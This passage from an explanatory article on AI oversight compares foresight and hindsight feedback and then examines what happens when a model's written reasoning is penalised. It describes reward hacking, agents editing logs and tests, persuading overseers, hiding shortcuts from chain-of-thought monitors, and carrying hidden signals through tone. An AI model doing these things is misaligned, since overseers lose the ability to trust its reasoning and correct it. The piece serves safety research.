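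In their reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues say that RLHS remedies a single-step hack but brings back the risk of multi-step ones. They cite the loan task, where the multi-step hack returned once approval depended on a frozen model's decision. For future superhuman systems, they think it will be safer to keep foresight feedback and address persuasion in other ways, such as scalable oversight, meaning methods that help overseers judge work they couldn't judge alone.

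They also explain how simulated outcomes can go wrong. If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, the agent can't benefit from a trick the overseer would never carry out, but it can benefit from nudging the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly. If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator is slightly safer in one respect, because the agent can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

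RLHS in the shop is closest to having the overseer finish the task, because a simulated user makes the purchase. Only one decision follows the conversation and its result is easy to check, which leaves little room for a multi-step trick. In the loan task, the measured outcome itself rewarded the use of nationality, so any feedback that depended on that outcome passed on the wrong incentive. The two sets of results are compatible because the shop had a sound outcome measure and an easily misled evaluator, while the loan task had a faulty outcome measure.

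A shop could also show the evaluator the product's real features before they rate the advice. This would still be foresight feedback, but it would expose the false claim about 8K resolution without depending on anything the chatbot caused. The main experiments compared hindsight with ratings from users who hadn't seen those features, so they don't show how much of hindsight's benefit the facts alone would provide. Checking the facts in advance works for product features, but it can't replace hindsight when nobody yet knows whether a plan will succeed.

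### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

The choice depends on whether the agent can more easily distort the overseer's forecast or the outcome the overseer later sees. Hindsight suits the shop because the chatbot can't change a television's resolution. It suits the debugging agent less well, because the agent can edit the logs and perhaps the tests the reviewer would use to judge the result.

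A developer could measure this influence by having experts audit a random sample of steps in much more detail than ordinary training allows. If foresight scores rise during training but audited quality doesn't, the agent is probably learning to persuade the overseer. If hindsight scores rise without an improvement in audited quality, it is probably learning to make outcomes look good. The audits would have to continue throughout training, because the agent may not learn to exploit either kind of score until later.

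This test works only if the auditors can recognise the tampering, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that people eventually won't be able to. The developer would then have to compare the harm from each kind of failure. A chatbot that misleads shoppers causes bad purchases, which the shop will notice when customers return them. An agent that learns to alter its own test results can corrupt every later judgment of its work, so foresight seems the safer default for that agent, even though it makes useful but unusual steps harder to reward.

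If the record of what happened is reliable, hindsight can also correct mistakes the agent did nothing to cause, such as the judging model's low score for opening the microwave.

### When the rewarded step is written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they act or answer. In ordinary outcome training, nobody scores this text directly, and training changes it only because some reasoning leads to better-rewarded answers. The text can therefore reveal things that aren't apparent from the answer. A coding model might write that the tests cover only three inputs, then produce a program that works only for those three. A monitor that reads the reasoning can detect this shortcut even if the tests can't.

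If training penalizes the model when the monitor flags a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcut, just as the agent that earned money online could hide its fraud from a scan. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5, the shortcut earns 0.9, and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 0.6. Suppose also that the monitor detects every shortcut the model discusses openly but only a tenth of those it takes silently.

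| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, discussed openly | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Shortcut, taken silently | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut earns more than either. Honesty would earn the most only if the monitor detected more than two thirds of silent shortcuts. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the same argument about safety rules. If breaking a rule earns more than obeying it, even after subtracting the expected penalty, training can teach an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle, and more training can make it better at evading the monitor.

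A short horizon wouldn't remove this incentive if the reasoning and the answer belong to the same turn, because one reward would cover both. Judging each sentence of the reasoning separately wouldn't help either, because the agent could still avoid the penalty for an incriminating sentence by leaving it out.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model when a monitor flags its reasoning as suspect can lead it to hide its bad intentions while it continues to misbehave. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* how Google later encountered this problem when a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

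Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail about this run, which was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

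If the 26 per cent fairly measures the increase in the model's shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of shortcuts it mentioned at all fell by only about a tenth. A developer counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking roughly as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because an outcome reward with exploitable flaws can encourage shortcuts by itself.

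Text can also carry information that a monitor isn't looking for. In MONA's loan task, Farquhar and colleagues compared the ordinary agent's rewrites of two applications that differed only in nationality. Both applicants earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio for the Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, but warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income. Neither rewrite mentioned nationality, but the difference in tone was enough to convey it to the next turn.

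### What this means for scoring reasoning

Step scores are safest when the text is the work the overseer wants. If a mathematician needs a proof, an invalid line is a fault in the product, so a PRM that detects it is checking what the mathematician needs. But when the score is meant to measure whether the model's intentions are honest, the text is only evidence of how the model reached its decision, and training can raise the score by changing the text without making the intentions more honest.

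A model might guess an answer from a pattern in the questions and then write a valid derivation to satisfy the PRM. The derivation could still be useful to a reader, but it would not show how the model got the answer. This failure differs from padding a solution with empty steps to exploit a PRM, because every line the PRM checks could be correct.

An overseer can compromise by scoring the agent's tool calls, edits and submitted explanation, but not its private reasoning. This makes credit assignment harder, because one command's score has to cover all the reasoning that led to it. But it also preserves some evidence about the agent's intentions, which may matter more than faster learning if the outcome measure is flawed.

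Laboratories have moved in this direction. Google cites the accidental penalty as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI reads models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour but aims to avoid putting strong training pressure on it. Its system cards report how well monitors can use that reasoning. OpenAI also began to report how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning, as an early warning that the model might be able to hide its thoughts. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models have generally shown more of this ability than OpenAI's.

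Such a policy has proved hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw the chain of thought (CoT) for part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

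Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but explained how a serious effect could have escaped notice. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down only then. The penalty would affect about 15 in every million training episodes, too few to change average scores noticeably, but training at that scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The rest of the model's reasoning would look the same, so a general test of monitorability could miss the change.

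Reasoning can become less informative even when it isn't scored. Redwood Research points out that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning, and that a new model trained on an older model's text may inherit its habits. Baum argues that outcome rewards can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model constructs a justification for breaking a rule, even if no grader reads it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom report two runs from a small experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment despite instructions not to. The model's reasoning matched its actions in the run without a Kullback–Leibler penalty on drift from the original model, but not in the run with one. Two runs can't establish the cause, but the penalty might have kept the reasoning close to its original, innocent wording while the reward changed the model's behaviour.
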